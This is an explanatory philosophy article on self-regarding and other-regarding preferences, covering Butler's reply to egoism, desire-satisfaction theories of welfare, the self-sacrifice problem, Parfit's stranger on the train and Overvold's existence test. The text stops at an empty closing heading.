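# Self-regarding and other-regarding preferences

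## What is a self-regarding preference, and what is an other-regarding one?

A self-regarding preference is about the agent's own life: the agent's experiences, body, achievements, relations or standing. An other-regarding preference is about how things are beyond that life. It may concern other people, animals, or something with no point of view, such as a forest. A woman who wants her bad knee to heal has a self-regarding preference. If she also wants the river in her home town to stay clean, though she has moved abroad and will never see it again, that preference is other-regarding.

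Philosophers and economists need the distinction for several purposes. Many explain welfare (how well a life goes for the one who lives it, also called well-being) by what people want, so they must say whether a clean river benefits a woman on another continent who wants it clean. Anyone who makes public decisions by adding up what people want must decide whether to count their wishes about one another. Infants, animals and people not yet born cannot vote or pay for anything, so their fate depends heavily on what others want for them.

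### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that X is better than Y regardless of who is judging. It is comparative because it ranks one item against another, whereas "X is good" rates a single item.

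Economists commonly treat preferences as rankings of bundles of goods. But as the encyclopedia points out, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Because she cares about the result, most philosophers treat preferences as rankings of propositions, or states of the world. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik 2006) likewise describes an organism with a preference as wanting the world to be in one state rather than another, as an animal out in the rain wants to be warm and dry. States of the world suit this subject better than goods do, since a person can want a distant river to be clean even though it is not a good she could acquire.

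Suppose an agent can compare any two states, and whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C. In ordinary cases a theorist can then write her ranking as a utility function *u*, which gives each state a number so that she prefers A to B exactly when *u*(A) > *u*(B). The numbers represent only the order, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. The word "utility" is misleading here because economists once used it to mean pleasure, and explained preferences by the pleasure that people expected. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure such pleasure and that social scientists should use only the ranking. A high utility now means a high place in the ranking, so the woman's utility function can give a high number to a world with a clean river even if she gets no pleasure from it.

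A ranking of whole worlds combines different concerns. If the woman can pay either for surgery or for a group that guards the river, she has to compare a healed knee and a dirty river with a bad knee and a clean river. Her verdict is a total preference, all things considered. The labels "self-regarding" and "other-regarding" apply instead to what the encyclopedia calls partial preferences, each of which ranks the alternatives in one respect. Someone who saw only which option she paid for could not tell how much she cared about her knee or the river.

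Philosophers call a preference instrumental when it is for a means to something else. A nurse with an injured knee wants an appointment with a physiotherapist because she wants the knee to heal, and would no longer want the appointment if it healed by itself. An intrinsic preference is for something as an end, or "for its own sake", the phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses to explain intrinsic value. To tell whether someone's preferences are self-regarding or other-regarding, one has to look at the ends. A man who sells trout from a river also wants the river clean, but if he wants this only for the income, his intrinsic preference is about his own livelihood. The nurse, on the other hand, may want her knee to heal mainly so that she can get back to her patients.

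How somebody came to have an end is a different matter again. Schmidtz, in *Reasons for Altruism*, argues that people have self-regarding reasons to cultivate concern for others, because a person who cares only about herself has less to live for. Someone might take up volunteering because she is lonely. If she comes to care about the people she helps for their own sake, that concern is other-regarding whatever brought her to it. (Schmidtz compares a person who tries, for the sake of his health, to acquire a liking for vegetables.)

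A preference is satisfied when the preferred state occurs, which is different from the person feeling satisfied. Either can happen without the other. If a friend writes to the woman that the river is clean when it is not, she feels content, but her preference is not satisfied. Her preference is satisfied if the river is clean, even if nobody tells her and she feels nothing. The same distinction applies to self-regarding preferences, since a strong painkiller could persuade her that her knee had healed when it had not.

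Tomasik tests this with the example of a dying grandfather who asks that his fortune go to his favourite grandson. Only one person hears the request, and if she keeps quiet, she will receive part of the money and can give it to important charities. The grandfather dies trusting her, so he will never feel let down. But if he wanted his grandson to have the money, and not merely to believe that his grandson would get it, his preference goes unsatisfied when she keeps quiet. Tomasik admits that it sounds odd to speak of violating a dead man's preference. He is unsure how much moral weight it deserves, but there is little doubt that the preference went unsatisfied under the definition just given.

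### Something "out there"

People who want less poverty, more tolerance or fewer human rights abuses care, in Tomasik's words, about something "out there" in the world. They would still care even if they weren't around to see it, or could fool themselves into thinking they had succeeded. The woman's preference for a clean river is of this kind. She would turn down a pill that made her believe the river was clean for the rest of her life if taking it meant a factory could empty its tanks into the river.

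This test is a good guide to other-regarding preferences, but it is too broad as a definition. Most people want their friends to actually like them, even if the friends could pretend convincingly, yet that is a preference about their own relationships. Tomasik's examples show the difficulty. He counts worry about one's honour as a self-directed preference, but he treats the wish that nobody read one's private diary as a wish about the external world, although it concerns the writer's privacy as closely as honour concerns her standing. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests, some of which depend on what the preference is about and others on whether it persists when the agent is unaffected. For ordinary purposes, one can ask whether the preferred state is part of the agent's own life.

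The "other" in "other-regarding" does not have to be a person or even a creature. Tomasik mentions deep ecologists, who want nature left untouched even where no human will ever observe it. He does not share this preference and adds that a great many animals may suffer in untouched nature, so a sincere other-regarding preference can be bad for most of the beings it affects.

### Selfishness, malice and feeling

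Wanting one's knee to heal is a self-regarding preference, but it isn't selfish. People are selfish when they pursue their own ends at other people's expense, and two people with the same self-regarding preference can differ completely in what they are willing to do to satisfy it. "Other-regarding" doesn't mean "altruistic" either, since Schmidtz uses "altruism" only for actions motivated by regard for others. He distinguishes two attitudes behind such actions, which are concern, or caring how other people fare, and respect, or accepting limits on how one treats them. A person can have one without the other. In his examples, Joe would never violate anyone's rights but doesn't care how anyone fares, while Jane wants to feed the poor and has no qualms about taking other people's money to do it.

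In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill tried to identify actions that affect only the agent, in order to protect them from society's interference. Schmidtz observes that this line is notoriously hard to draw, because anyone who dislikes an activity can claim that it affects her in some way. But a preference can be self-regarding even when acting on it affects others. Someone who wants to master the trumpet has a preference about his own achievements, whether or not his practice disturbs the neighbors.

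The distinction also doesn't separate good preferences from bad ones, since spite is other-regarding. A man who wants his former business partner to go bankrupt, even if he could never learn of it, has a fully other-regarding preference. A single action can also stem from several preferences. Schmidtz imagines a Robin Hood who robs to help the poor, to make himself look good and to hurt the rich, and calls the action altruistic, self-serving and vicious at once.

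Feeling is also a poor guide to whether a preference is self-regarding or other-regarding. Everyone presumably prefers not to dangle upside down from an elephant's trunk. Tomasik uses this as an example of a passive preference, one that a person holds without ever thinking about it, and it is plainly self-regarding. Other-regarding preferences can come with strong feeling or hardly any. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Schmidtz quotes, distinguishes a person who feels sick at knowing about torture from a person who feels no worse for it but thinks it wrong and is ready to stop it. Sen calls the first attitude sympathy and the second commitment. He regards sympathy as egoistic because the sympathetic person still acts to satisfy a preference of her own. Schmidtz disagrees, saying that whether a preference is egoistic depends on its content, not on the mere fact that somebody has it.

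Some preferences are both self-regarding and other-regarding. A woman who wants to be a good friend wants something for her friend, and she also wants to be a certain kind of person. We can separate the two wishes by imagining that somebody else gives the friend all the help he needs. Her wish for him to do well is then satisfied, but her wish to be the one who stood by him is not. Schmidtz thinks that the distinction between caring about others and caring only about oneself stays sharp even where Mill's distinction between actions blurs. That seems right about the two ideas, but it is less clear that every actual wish fits neatly under one of them.

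### The argument that every preference is self-regarding

According to an old argument, the distinction is empty. Whatever a person wants, the desire is her own, and satisfying it gives her pleasure. On this view, she does everything for herself, so her preference about the river is as self-regarding as her preference about the knee.

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman who later became Bishop of Durham, drew this distinction in *Fifteen Sermons*, which he preached at the Rolls Chapel in London and published in 1726. He was arguing against the "selfish" theorists, above all Thomas Hobbes. Butler grants that love of one's neighbour is one's own affection, and that the pleasure of gratifying it is one's own pleasure. If that is enough to make it self-love, then no creature can act from anything else. But people who talked this way, he says, would soon need new words for the difference between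 a man who coolly works out what will be to his advantage and a man who brings certain ruin on himself to destroy an enemy or save a friend. All the two have in common is that each acts on his own inclination, which is self-love in the first man and hatred or love of somebody else in the second.

The mistake is to infer what a preference is about from who has it. The philosopher C. D. Broad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*, described it as confusing "the ownership of an impulse with its object". In Schmidtz's terms, a rational agent serves preferences *of* oneself, which may or may not be preferences *regarding* oneself. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, similarly say that the theory of rational choice always works with the interests of a self but need not assume that the self is interested in itself. Another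 objection comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, which compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade with one who pushes someone else onto it. Each does what he most wants, so the trivial argument implies that they are equally selfish, which hardly anyone believes.

Butler also argues against the idea that people really want the pleasure of getting a thing rather than the thing itself. Getting a thing pleases us, he says, only because we already had an appetite for it; otherwise eating food would please us no more than swallowing a stone. So the appetite must aim at the food, and the pleasure comes after. Commentators disagree about whether this argument works. An egoist could accept that hunger must come before the pleasure of eating and still hold that hungry people seek food for the sake of that pleasure.

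Butler refuted only the trivial argument for psychological egoism, although Broad thought he had refuted the thesis itself. *Psychological Egoism* (May 2011) defines the thesis as the claim that people are always ultimately motivated by what they take to be their own interest. If Pam saves Jim from a burning office building, an egoist of this kind maintains that she ultimately sought some benefit for herself, whether or not she knew it. This is a claim about human motives that could be true or false, and no point about words refutes it. But it needs Butler's distinction, because if every preference were self-regarding by definition, we would discover nothing by learning that Pam's was.

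### Other names for the distinction

Several writers draw a line close to this one under other names, and the river often ends up in a different place.

| Vocabulary | On one side | On the other side | The wish for a clean river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Self-love: the general desire for one's own happiness | Particular affections: desires for particular external things | A particular affection |
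| Economists | Self-regarding preferences, about one's own payoff | Social preferences, about other people's payoffs or how fairly people share | Neither, unless the river changes somebody's payoff |
| Ronald Dworkin | Personal preferences, about what I do or get | External preferences, about what other people do or get | Unclear, unless the wish is that other people should have clean water |
| David Gauthier | Non-tuistic preferences, which take no interest in the interests of the person one is dealing with | Tuistic preferences, which do take such an interest | Non-tuistic in most dealings |

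Butler's distinction is the furthest from modern usage. He groups hunger and ambition with benevolence because they aim at external things, food and honour. A present-day writer would call hunger and ambition self-regarding, because eating and winning honours are part of a person's own life.

Dworkin, a legal philosopher, drew the distinction to argue that social decisions should ignore external preferences. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* gives my wish to be rich as an example of a personal preference and my wish that another person be poor as an example of an external one. It adds that critics have doubted whether anyone can separate the two kinds clearly. The river example shows one reason for doubt. Dworkin's definitions mention only what people do or get, but the woman may want the river clean even if nobody gets anything from it. The economists' two categories similarly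 leave out preferences about anything that is not a payoff to someone.

"Non-tuistic" comes from the Latin *tu*, "you". In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier sets out to derive morality from the choices of rational agents, and Margaret Moore describes his starting point as the "self-interested (non-tuist) utility-maximizer". But a preference can be non-tuistic without being self-interested. A charity's buyer who haggles over the price of blankets for refugees may give no weight to the seller's interests. Her preference for a low price is then non-tuistic, but she holds it for the refugees' sake.

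## Is everything a person wants good for that person?

Suppose a woman who has moved abroad wants a river to stay clean, and it does, but she never hears about it. A hedonist, who thinks that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, can say that her life is no better for it without considering what her preference was about. Philosophers who explain welfare by what people want must either accept that she benefits or explain why this preference, unlike her preference for a healed knee, has no bearing on how her life goes. To explain that, they need the distinction between self-regarding and other-regarding preferences, or some other way to tell which preferences affect a person's welfare.

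### The desire-satisfaction theory and its scope

According to the desire-satisfaction theory, something is good for a person to the extent that the person desires it. (Writers on welfare tend to say "desire" where economists say "preference", and little turns on the difference.) Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the simplest version. It is good in itself for us to get what we want, and bad in itself for us to want something that does not come about. The stronger the desire, the greater the benefit or harm. "Getting" has the thin sense explained earlier, in which the desired thing happens, whatever the person feels or knows. If we could measure the strength of desires, a person's welfare over a whole life would be

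*W* = (total strength of satisfied desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires).

The formula doesn't include what a desire is about. If the woman wants the clean river and the healed knee equally, each adds the same amount.

One attraction of the theory is that nothing can be good for a person unless he wants it. The philosopher Peter Railton thought a view of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if what was good for him might not appeal to him at all. The theory also explains why friendship and knowledge seem good for everybody, since nearly everybody wants them. Economists came to it because they needed something they could measure. According to Heathwood, they first used desires as a guide to welfare and later treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

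People desire many things that do not seem to make their own lives better, which is known as the scope problem. As the philosopher James Griffin put it, desires "spread themselves so widely over the world". Derek Parfit gave the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller on a train meets a stranger with what people believe to be a fatal disease, feels for him and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the traveller never finds out that the stranger later recovers. On the simple theory, the recovery makes the traveller's own life go better, which Parfit thought implausible. Yu (2022) lists odder cases in *Hidden Desires*, such as a desire that the number of atoms in the universe be prime, or that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue.

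An obvious repair is to count only self-regarding desires. Mark Overvold, for example, counted only desires for states of affairs that can obtain at a given time only if the agent exists then. But restrictions of this kind seem to exclude too much. Some fans want their team to win as strongly as they want anything in their own lives, and Heathwood finds it hard to believe that they gain nothing when it does. The same goes for devoted parents whose children flourish. So anyone attracted to the theory has a reason to count all desires, if the counterexamples can be answered.

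### Can anyone sacrifice himself?

Overvold had a second complaint, which he published in 1980. He imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. The father isn't rich, but he has a large life insurance policy, and he takes his own life so that they can have the money. All four graduate and live happily. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, fills in the alternative. If the father had chosen to live, he would have felt guilty from time to time, got over it, and enjoyed a long and satisfying life. He knows all this when he decides. Surely he gives up something for his sons, but the desire-satisfaction theory seems to imply that he does not:

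1. A person sacrifices himself only if he acts voluntarily, knows what will follow, and ends up worse off than he would have been had he acted otherwise.
2. When people act voluntarily, they do what they most want to do, all things considered.
3. If welfare is getting what one wants, the outcome that a fully informed person most wants is also the best outcome for him.
4. So no voluntary and informed act can leave a person worse off than an alternative would have, and self-sacrifice is impossible.
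5. But people do sacrifice themselves, as the father did.
6. So the theory is false, or it must leave some desires out.

The reasoning resembles the argument that Butler attacked, except that here satisfying a desire counts as a benefit to a person because the desire is theirs. Sen called the result "definitional egoism". Richard Brandt, who had defended a desire theory, accepted Overvold's criticism and agreed that some of his desires must add nothing to his welfare.

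One can resist the argument at several points. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, considers the reply that step 2 is false because a belief that one ought to do something can move a person without any desire. That would allow for sacrifices made from duty. But someone who dies to save a person he loves seems to be a clear case of acting from desire, and it would be awkward if a theory of welfare depended on a disputed theory of motivation.

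Heathwood instead rejects step 3, which he thinks confuses two theories. Life Preferentism, as he calls it, ranks the lives open to a person by which whole life he prefers when he chooses. If that theory is right, Overvold's argument succeeds. Desire Satisfactionism, the theory in the formula above, ranks lives by the number and strength of the desires he would have and satisfy during each one, whatever he thinks of that life as a whole.

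Suppose, using invented numbers, that the short life satisfies the father's desire that his sons go to college, worth 100, but ends with frustrations worth −10, for a total of 90. The long life frustrates the college desire, worth −100, but satisfies later desires worth 1,000 on balance, for a total of 900. He still prefers the short life because, when he chooses, he cares more about his sons than about all the things he would later come to want. He knowingly chooses what is far worse for him, so his act counts as a sacrifice under the theory, even when all his desires are included.

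Heathwood uses a story to show that someone can see clearly that one life would satisfy her desires better and still prefer another. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one she lives in luxury and enjoys wanting it, while everybody else is miserable and she does not mind. In the other she toils and hates it, while everybody else flourishes and she has stopped caring whether they do. She chooses the life of toil, even though it satisfies hardly any of her desires, not even the benevolent one that made her choose it. In ordinary life, people show the same gap between present preference and future satisfaction whenever they put off going to the dentist.

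Life Preferentism has a defect of its own, which also helps Heathwood. People change their minds about the life they are leading. If their opinion of it settled its value, the same life could be both good and bad overall, depending on when they were asked. A sum of satisfactions and frustrations over the whole life does not change in this way.

The father loses decades, but smaller sacrifices are harder for Heathwood to explain, because the agent may lose nothing later on. In his example, Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but decides to help at a soup kitchen. If all evening she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco, she seems to get more of what she wants there and so to give up nothing. Heathwood replies that we should judge how good the disco would have been for her by the desires she would have had there. She would have wanted to hear the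 song that was playing and to dance with whoever she was dancing with, and she might have forgotten about the soup kitchen. An objector can stipulate that she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, but then it is no longer obvious that going to the soup kitchen was worse for her.

That answer explains the size of the loss well, but it still implies that Alice spends the evening doing what she most wants. Mariqueo-Russell points out that many sacrifices do not feel like this. A volunteer who spends a sunny day handing out dull but important leaflets about air pollution, when he could be lying in the park, seems to frustrate his stronger desires at the time. Mariqueo-Russell's explanation is that desires do not move people in proportion to their strength, and the volunteer acts on a weaker desire that moves him more. He offers some independent evidence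 for this in the case of a severely depressed man who longed to attend his son's wedding and was heartbroken that he could not get out of bed. If this explanation is right, we can no longer infer the strength of a desire from what a person chooses, which is how economists have usually hoped to measure it.

### Counting the stranger after all

Heathwood's and Mariqueo-Russell's replies both allow for sacrifice, but neither helps with the traveller on the train. He sacrifices nothing, and the theory still counts the fulfilment of his desire for the stranger's recovery as good for him. Anyone who keeps the theory unrestricted has to defend that conclusion, which Parfit found implausible.

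Lukas, in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, accepts that the traveller benefits. He hopes only to persuade people who already like the desire-based approach that such cases are no reason to give up its unrestricted form. As Yu summarises the argument, Lukas also explains why the benefit is easy to miss. People have few desires about matters so remote from their lives, and those few are usually weak. The traveller's concern for a man he met once is a small part of everything he wants, so the man's recovery benefits him only a little, and we mistake this small benefit for no benefit at all.

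This may be right about one passing wish. But Yu imagines a sociable traveller who is always meeting strangers, forms a strong desire about each stranger's life, and never sees any of them again. All these desires are satisfied. The benefits can't all be small in this case, and if Lukas is right, the man's life has gone wonderfully for reasons he knows nothing about. Most of us would still say he has gained little or nothing.

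Yu agrees with Lukas that the traveller benefits, but adds that people who want something usually also want to know whether it has happened. If someone said he wanted his mother to be happy but didn't want to know whether she was, we would doubt his concern. So the traveller presumably wants to know whether the stranger recovered, although the story doesn't mention this desire, and he never finds out. Yu gives the desire for a recovery a strength of 5 and the desire to know a strength of 3. The traveller gains 5 when the stranger recovers and loses 3 because he never learns of it, for a net gain of 2. If he had heard the news, he would have gained 8. Yu's explanation is that we notice the traveller gains much less than someone who hears the news, and wrongly conclude that he gains nothing.

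One might object that the desire to know is frustrated from the day they part, long before the recovery, so it cannot hide a benefit that comes later. Yu replies that the desire is conditional. The traveller wants to know the outcome once there is one, and until then his desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated.

Yu isolates the benefit by imagining a traveller who wants the stranger to recover but has no wish either to know or not to know whether this happens. Yu thinks the traveller's life goes slightly better than if he had never formed the desire. Readers who do not share that intuition will gain little from the comparison. Yu also admits that a remote desire can be much stronger than the wish to know whether it is satisfied. A person might spend a great deal to help people living centuries from now but hardly anything to find out whether they will flourish. If they do flourish, the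 theory implies that she benefits greatly, and her frustrated curiosity is too weak to mask that benefit, so Yu does not claim to have solved the problem.

The subtraction has another weakness. To find out what the stranger's recovery does for the traveller, we should compare the traveller's life if the stranger recovers with his life if the stranger dies. He hears nothing either way, so his desire to know is frustrated in both cases. On Yu's numbers, he ends up with 5 − 3 = 2 if the stranger recovers and −5 − 3 = −8 if the stranger dies. The difference is 10, the same as it would be if he had no desire to know. So Yu may have explained why the traveller's total looks unimpressive, but not why the stranger's recovery seems to make no difference to him.

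### Wanting something and finding it attractive

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) no longer counts everything that people call a desire as relevant to well-being. He starts from an ambiguity in the word "want", using a story from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man longs to go for a country walk after a morning's work, but a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance, and with a sinking heart he goes to sit with him instead. He chose to go, so in one sense he must have wanted that more than the walk. Yet he could truthfully say that he did not want to go at all.

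Heathwood distinguishes behavioural desire, which is a disposition to try to bring something about, from genuine attraction, which involves finding the prospect appealing and feeling some enthusiasm for it. He proposes that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. An example from Warren Quinn supports this view. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off, though nothing about doing so appeals to him. It is hard to see how turning on each radio could make his life go better.

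This explains small sacrifices more naturally than the appeal to later desires did. In Heathwood's main example, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full and let your friend have it. You still crave the slice all evening but would not change your decision, because you think it was right and selfless. In the behavioural sense, you got what you most wanted. But what attracted you was the pizza, so you gave up something that would have been good for you. We can describe the volunteer with the leaflets in the same way, without supposing that weak desires have unusual power over him.

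The proposal allows other-regarding desires to count, since people can be attracted to almost anything. Heathwood accepts that giving your friend the slice may have been best for you if you were delighted to see them eat it and would have felt guilty eating it yourself. He thinks theories that exclude all altruistic desires go wrong here, because they imply that neither a person who gives gladly nor one who gives reluctantly gains anything from the gift.

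In the train example, the traveller might be warmly attracted to the stranger's recovery, cheered by the thought of the man at home with his family. His desire would then pass Heathwood's test, so he would benefit if the stranger recovered, even if he never heard of it. A traveller who merely judged that the recovery would be good, and was ready to help pay the hospital bill, would gain nothing. On this proposal, whether the traveller benefits depends on how he wants the recovery. But Parfit doubted whether an event so far removed from the traveller's life could improve it, and the event is just as far removed when the traveller feels warmly about it.

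Heathwood's solution to this problem is that a satisfied desire benefits a person only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. He also describes this solution in the handbook chapter on desire fulfilment, and he notes that it does not rely on attraction. It fits the traveller's case well, because it would seem natural to call the stranger's recovery good for the traveller if a letter told him about it, and much less natural if no letter came.

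But an awareness requirement has implications that are hard to accept. It implies that someone whose spouse has a secret affair, and who would be horrified to learn of it, suffers no harm as long as the affair stays secret. Yu makes the same objection with an example of two businessmen who want the people around them to love and respect them. Neither has any belief about whether they do. One man's family and colleagues do love him, and the other's do not. The first man's life seems better, but the requirement implies that their lives are equally good in this respect, because neither is aware of getting what he wants.

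Mariqueo-Russell doubts that attraction is the right test even for sacrifice. People with mild anhedonia, a reduced capacity for interest and pleasure, may feel little enthusiasm for what they pursue, yet it seems wrong to say that getting it never benefits them. A parent may also find the thought of saving her children so inspiring that she is enthusiastic about a terrible sacrifice. Heathwood can answer the parent case by combining attraction with his earlier argument and pointing to everything she would have gone on to enjoy. Anhedonia is harder for him to answer, because on his view only what still attracts people with the condition counts toward their good.

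### The altruist's share of the cake

A judgement about how well one person's life goes affects everyone involved when somebody uses it to divide things between people. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, argues that a theory on which every preference reflects the agent's own welfare penalises people who care about others.

He adapts an example from Allan Gibbard in which Desdemona and Iago have to share a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if the rest would otherwise go to waste, but she prefers an even split, only because she thinks it is fair. Suppose a well-meaning official takes each person's preference as a report of what is best for that person, and looks for a compromise. The official concludes that the whole cake is best for Iago and half is best for Desdemona. Splitting the difference gives Iago three quarters and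 leaves Desdemona with one quarter, less than an even share, because she wanted to be fair.

The outcome gets worse for Desdemona if she accepts the official's method as the right way to be fair. She will then prefer to get a quarter. But under the theory this new preference reflects her welfare, so the official has to find a new compromise between a quarter for her and nothing. Her share then falls to an eighth, a sixteenth, and so on towards zero, while Iago's preference stays the same. Sobel concludes that the process can stop only when Desdemona most wants Iago to have the whole cake. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, admitted in reply to Gibbard that the problem had always bothered him. "Penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable," he wrote, but he found it hard to state a coherent position.

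Sobel thinks that the official misunderstood Desdemona's answer. She said how she would divide the cake if it were up to her, and he treated this as her claim on it. Friends choosing a film run into the same confusion, since "I'd like us to see this one" can mean that it would be the best choice for the group or simply that it gets the speaker's vote. Sobel proposes an "autonomy principle", under which people decide for themselves which of their concerns should count on their behalf, knowing how someone will combine them with everybody else's. Desdemona could then put forward her appetite and leave fairness to the official. (A related worry is double counting, in which one person's benefit gets extra weight because other people want it too.)

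The charge applies fully to Life Preferentism, because that theory measures what is best for a person by her overall preference. Heathwood's later theory partly avoids it. If Desdemona craves the cake as much as Iago does and wants fairness only as a matter of duty, the theory counts her craving and not her wish for fairness, so her claim is as strong as his. But if she delighted in watching Iago eat, she would still get less cake. An official who wanted the greatest total welfare would give Iago more, since each of his mouthfuls would please them both. An official who wanted to make them equally well off would do the same, because Desdemona would already be gaining from Iago's share. Heathwood could reply that this doesn't penalize her, since she really does gain, but it still seems a poor return for her generosity.

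### The price of each answer

Those who count every desire toward a person's good can still allow for self-sacrifice if they add up satisfactions over a life instead of asking which life the person prefers. But they have to accept, as in the traveller's case, that a person's life can go much better or worse because of events he never hears of, and that the effect grows with the strength of his concern. Lukas is willing to accept this, and it is not a contradiction. Those who add an awareness requirement avoid this conclusion only by accepting that a betrayal no one discovers does no harm.

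Those who exclude some desires can say that the traveller gains nothing, but they must then say the same of the fan and the devoted parent, or explain why those cases differ. Excluding only moral desires would not be enough. David Sobel remarks that if he came to want the greatest possible welfare for everyone named David, this desire would be neither moral nor closely tied to his own welfare. He also questions whether welfare matters as much once the theory is restricted. A person may prefer the survival of 10,000 acres of rain forest to an important boost to her own career. If the forest is not part of her welfare, someone who promotes only her welfare will help her career and ignore what she cares about more. It is then less obvious that other people should consider only her welfare when they take her into account. Restricting the theory also requires a way of telling which desires count.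 Parfit suggested counting only desires about our own lives, but admitted that it is unclear which ones those are.

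## What makes a preference about oneself?

One test of whether a preference is about oneself is whether the desired thing is part of one's life. The test gives a clear answer for a healed knee or a distant river, but a less clear one for a novelist who wants readers after her death. The books are her life's work, but she will be dead when those readers open them. Philosophers have tried to be more exact by asking whether the desired thing could happen without the person, how much of herself she puts into it, or for whose sake she wants it.

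Five wishes bring out how these definitions differ:

- A traveller wants a stranger he met on a train to be cured.
- A witness wants above all to do her duty by testifying against a violent gang, although she will have to give up her home, her job and her friends.
- A novelist wants people to read her books after she is dead.
- A father wants his daughter to win an award.
- A man wishes that the number of years between his death and the end of Western civilisation will be even.

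Few people would say that the traveller or the man with the even number gains anything when his wish comes true. The witness seems to lose by doing what she most wants. The father's case seems to depend on how he wants the award. The novelist's case divides philosophers because they disagree about whether anything that happens after a person's death can be good for her.

### Could it happen without the agent?

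Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, put his definition in a footnote. An act is in a person's self-interest, he proposed, if and only if she would most want to perform it when fully informed about her alternatives and moved only by certain of her rational desires. The desires he had in mind are for features or outcomes that logically require her to exist at the time they obtain. So a desire of agent *A* for an outcome *x* counts only if

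"*x* obtains at time *t*" entails "*A* exists at time *t*".

The word "logically" excludes wishes whose fulfilment depends on the person's existence only in practice. A scholar may be the only living person who can translate a certain poem, but somebody else could, without contradiction, translate it after he dies, so his wish for a translation to appear fails the test. His wish to translate the poem himself passes, because he cannot translate anything at a time when he does not exist.

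Overvold adopted the restriction because the agent is an "essential constituent" of the outcomes that pass, whereas the other outcomes can obtain whether or not she exists. He allowed that those other outcomes may still affect her welfare through their effects. For example, news of the stranger's recovery might cheer the traveller up. The traveller presumably wants to be cheerful, and that wish passes. The recovery is then useful to him as a means to being cheerful, as good weather might be.

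To apply the test, we turn each wish into a sentence and ask whether it could be true at a time when the person does not exist. "The stranger recovers" could be true the day after the traveller dies, so the wish doesn't count as self-regarding, which seems right. The man with the even number will be dead by the time the years can be counted, so his wish fails the test too. The daughter could win her award after her father's death, so his wish also fails, whatever his reasons for it. If he wanted to be sitting in the hall when she won, that wish would pass.

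The witness's case is a problem for Overvold's restriction. "I testify" cannot be true at a time when she doesn't exist, so her wish to do her duty meets the restriction. The philosopher David Velleman raised this objection, and Overvold's use of the word "want" makes it harder to answer. Overvold meant the word to cover every kind of motive, so somebody who acts from a sense of duty wants to do her duty. The witness wants this more than she wants to keep her home, her job and her friends. It follows that testifying is in her self-interest and that she sacrifices nothing. Yet Overvold introduced the restriction to leave room for self-sacrifice. It does so for a father who dies to pay for his sons' education, because the sons can go to college without him, but not for people who sacrifice themselves out of conscience.

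Darwall (1997), in *Self-Interest and Self-Concern*, illustrates a related gap with Tarzan, who wants Jane to be happy and believes that she will be happier if she never sees him again. So he wants to live the rest of his life without her. That wish passes the test, since he must exist in order to live without her. But he has it only because he wants Jane to be happy, and that wish fails the test. Darwall's partial remedy is to count only intrinsic desires. If the witness wants to testify only as a means of protecting her neighbours, her wish is now excluded too. But if she wants to do her duty as an end, as some people do, the definition still implies that she gives up nothing.

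The philosopher Krister Bykvist pointed out that any wish of the form "that I have feature *F*" passes the test, even when having the feature depends entirely on how other things are. For example, a person might want to live in a universe with an even number of stars. She can't live in a universe without existing, so this counts as a wish about her own life. Almost any remote wish can pass if it is suitably worded. The traveller's wish that the stranger recover fails the test, but a wish to be alive in a world where the stranger recovers passes. This small addition hardly seems enough to make the recovery good for him.

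The test also excludes too much. The novelist's wish for posthumous readers fails because she will no longer exist when they come along. Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, observes that even an undated wish for appreciation fails, because it could come true after the author's death. Yet most people would say that appreciation during her lifetime is good for an author who wants it. Overvold could answer that the author has two wishes, one for readers while she lives and one for readers afterwards, and that the first passes. Von Kriegstein finds this division somewhat artificial. Even if we accept it, the novelist's wish for posthumous readers still fails for the same reason as the wish for an even number of years. Someone who thinks later readers can be good for the novelist will want to distinguish these two wishes, but the test gives them no way to do so.

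Preferences about one's children raise the same difficulty. Darwall borrows Parfit's example of a parent who wants to give his children an upbringing that suits their futures. Being a good parent may be an important part of his welfare, but whether he succeeded may depend on what happens to the children after he dies.

Bykvist suggested relaxing the condition so that the outcome need only entail that the agent existed at some time. "People are reading my books" meets this condition, because I must have existed to write them. But so does "the number of years between my death and the end of Western civilisation is even", because I must have lived in order to die. As von Kriegstein notes, the relaxed condition also readmits the wish of the father who dies for his sons, which the original restriction was meant to exclude.

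There may be a deeper reason why repairs of this kind fail. Dale Dorsey gives the example of wanting to spend one's life travelling to poor villages to vaccinate children. For one man this might be a lifelong goal on which the success of his life depends, while another might see it as a sacrifice he wants to make on moral grounds. Both want the same thing, so no test based only on what they want can tell them apart. Bykvist thinks their wishes do differ, because one man wants to take part in the vaccination himself and the other just wants the children vaccinated. That may be true of some pairs, but the second man may also want to go in person, perhaps because he thinks he has no right to leave the work to others.

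### How much the agent puts into it

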